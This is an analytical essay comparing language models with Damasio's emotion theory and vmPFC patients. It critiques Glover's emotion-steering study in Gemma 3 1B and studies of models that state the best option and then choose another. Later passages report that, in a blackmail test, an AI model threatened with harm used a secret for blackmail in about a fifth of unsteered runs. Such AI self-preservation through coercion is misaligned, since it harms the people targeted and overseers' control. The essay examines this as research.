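In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), Jared Glover tried to reproduce Damasio's theory directly in a language model. He used Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by present standards. Glover works at a robotics company and is the paper's only human author. He credits a version of Claude with helping on the design, code, analysis and writing.

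Glover first found 310 features, or recurring patterns, that were active when the model read emotional text and nearly silent when it read neutral text. To store the emotion of an event, he recorded the 50 features that most distinguished it from other events. He could later add that pattern, which he called an echo, back into the model. This gave him four conditions:

- **Neither:** the model had no memory of past events, which he compared to amnesia.
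- **Record alone:** the model read a written account of what had happened. He compared this to a vmPFC patient.
- **Echo alone:** the model got the emotion pattern without the account.
- **Both:** the model got the account and the pattern, like a healthy person.

In the first experiment, the model had "memories" of being robbed, bitten and injured in a warehouse district and of being treated kindly in a sunny market. It then continued stories set in places that resembled the warehouse district to varying degrees. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how threatening each story was without being told the condition. A useful memory should make similar places seem more threatening without doing the same to safe ones, so Glover measured how steeply threat rose with similarity. The slope was 0.56 with neither the echo nor the written record, 0.80 with the echo alone, 1.20 with the record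 alone and 1.13 with both. The echo had an effect by itself, but the record had a larger one, and adding the echo to the record didn't increase the slope further.

In the second experiment, Gemma had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been hurt or delayed, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. It already tended to choose blue, and to choose whichever path came first in the question. Glover therefore asked the question in both orders and collected 20 valid answers for each order in each condition.

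| Given to the model | Good choices overall | Bad path listed first | Good path listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Echo alone | 22% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Record alone | 52% | 10% | 95% |
| Both | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the overall figures and the results with the bad path first. With the good path listed first, the record alone was enough for 19 good choices out of 20, and the echo brought no improvement. The whole benefit of the echo came from the other order, where the model had to overcome two habits at once. This complicates Glover's interpretation of the 52 per cent, which is that the model knows the blue path is bad but can't consistently act on it. The effect of order also distinguishes the model from Elliot, whose trouble with decisions had nothing to do with which option somebody mentioned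 first.

The strength of the echo is another problem. The first experiment used a strength of 0.05, relative to the usual size of the model's internal numbers, and the echo had no effect on choices. Glover then tried values between 0.01 and 0.30 and settled on 0.20, where good choices rose from 15 to 67 per cent. Choosing a setting because it works tends to make an effect look larger than it is. At 0.20, about half of the model's responses also drifted into unrelated stories.

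Glover does not report a control for the choice test in which he added a random pattern, or the wrong emotion, at the same strength. Perhaps any strong disruption would have weakened the model's habits enough for the record to take effect. The result with the echo alone counts against simple disruption, since random choices would have been right about half the time. But it doesn't rule out disruption that helps only when the model also has the record.

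The paper's claim to replicate "Damasio's core finding" is too strong. The paper calls its second experiment the Iowa Gambling Task, but it isn't, because the model makes one choice between two described paths and learns nothing from wins and losses. In the "patient" condition, an intact model reads about injuries, which presumably activates some of the same emotional features. The Iowa team argued in 1997 that emotional signals steer healthy players before they can explain the game, whereas Glover's echo had no measurable effect on choices without the written record.

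The experiment supports the narrower claim that, in one small model, an added emotional pattern helped written information override a strong habit. It would be worth repeating in a larger model with a proper control, by people who did not design the method.

### Stating the best option and choosing another

Three patients in the 1997 card study could say which decks were bad but still chose from them. Language models sometimes do something that looks similar. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), using Google's Gemma 2 models with two, nine and 27 billion parameters.

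In these tests, the models chose up to 50 times among several buttons with unknown average rewards. A good strategy is to score each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus that is larger for rarely tried buttons, and press the one with the highest score. This balances using what one knows against finding out more. The models' written reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time. But even when it was correct, 64 per cent of their actions were "greedy", meaning they pressed the button that had given the best rewards so far.

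The researchers found a simpler cause than missing emotion. The smallest model mostly copied whichever action appeared most often in its recent history, however low the reward. They suggest this comes from learning to imitate text. The largest model mostly avoided this copying but still stuck to buttons that had already given high rewards, and with ten buttons it never tried about a third of them. Further training that rewarded good results made the models explore more and narrowed the gap between reasoning and action.

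*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three options, using models of about seven billion parameters. Its figures are weaker evidence of knowing without doing, because the models seldom reasoned correctly, whereas the patients usually answer moral questions well. Qwen 2.5 reasoned correctly on only 13.7 per cent of steps, and on those steps it chose the right option 41.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. A version trained as a research assistant did slightly better, at 16.5 and 50.3 per cent.

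A newer study looked inside the model instead of relying on what it wrote. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, where it had to collect a key and unlock a door. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's beliefs about its position from its internal numbers, and estimated from its moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated, over 3,194 decisions:

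*belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made*

If the model's apparent beliefs make moving right worth 2 and moving up worth 1.5, then moving up leaves a gap of 0.5. The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move before reasoning, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The model's estimated beliefs were vaguer after reasoning, so better knowledge of its position can't explain the improvement.

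The estimates of what the model valued predicted its moves only 29 per cent of the time before it reasoned and 45 per cent afterwards, when guessing among four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time. Some of the gap may therefore reflect poor estimates. More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the model, asked separately, correctly said that a direction was blocked and then moved into the wall.

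Another result points to a difference from EVR. When Okcu and colleagues inserted part of the reasoning from one decision into another, the model's move tended to follow the inserted text, so the written reasoning strongly influenced what came next. EVR could talk sensibly through a problem and still not know what to do, so what he said had little effect on his choices. The researchers don't claim to have found the cause of each failure.

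The gap also isn't fixed in language models. The card game that Li and colleagues used is the same general kind of problem as the button task, and their larger models played it nearly as well as the best standard strategies. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. But a failing that shrinks with more reasoning, more training and probably more capable models looks like incomplete learning, whereas Elliot played the card game several times without improving.

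Moral examples are much rarer. In the blackmail test, the unsteered model usually expressed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead. This resembles the man with the orbitofrontal tumour who knew his conduct was inappropriate. But the researchers did not separately ask the model what the assistant ought to do, so we can't be sure it had reached a firm verdict and then ignored it.

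Another possible explanation has no counterpart in the patients. Sofroniew and colleagues compare a language model playing an assistant to an author writing a character. The test puts that character in danger and gives it a secret it can use for blackmail, as a thriller might. A model trained on many thrillers may continue the story as thrillers often do, including the character's doubts. If so, the doubts and the blackmail both come from the model's continuing a familiar kind of story, and the model has not failed to act on a judgment of its own.

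### Could trained preferences do the work of emotion?

In Damasio's theory, emotion marks options as good or bad so that people can act on what they know. Training might do the same for a language model without the model feeling anything. When Sofroniew and colleagues offered Claude pairs of activities, it strongly preferred being trusted with something important to helping someone cheat elderly people out of their savings. Before its training as an assistant, the model had broadly similar preferences but was less averse to harmful and unsafe tasks, so the later training apparently made it more averse to them.

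The button experiments support the same idea. Rewarding good results brought the Gemma models' choices closer to their reasoning, and this doesn't require assuming that the models enjoyed the rewards. If caring means having a motive or a pattern of action, a trained preference could in principle count as caring.

One objection is that the preference test recorded only which activity the model said it would prefer, and EVR would probably have given good answers too. A preference functions like an emotion only if it also controls what the model does when the rule is inconvenient. The early version blackmailed in about a fifth of the unsteered runs, and much more often after modest steering toward "desperation", which suggests that its aversion was fairly weak. But desperate people also do things they would normally refuse to do, and we don't conclude that they never cared.

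Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They argue that training imposes a system's "values" from outside, and that the system can't critically examine and revise them. They compare the system to a person whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. On this view, a model that refuses to defraud pensioners is following its makers' preferences and has none of its own.

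This is a good reason to doubt that a language model is autonomous, but a weaker reason to doubt that a trained preference can guide its conduct. Children don't choose their upbringing either, and many decent people have never examined the values they got from it. Formosa and colleagues allow that a future system might have a limited kind of moral agency without being conscious.

A trained preference may cover only cases like those in training. Compassion can move someone to act in a situation that no parent or teacher prepared them for, because another person's distress is enough to set it off. To test how far a model's preference extends, researchers could give it unfamiliar tasks in which being honest means failing and nobody mentions the rule, then ask it in a separate conversation what it should have done. The released Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely commits blackmail in a test that its developers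 know well, but it might behave differently in one they had not thought of.
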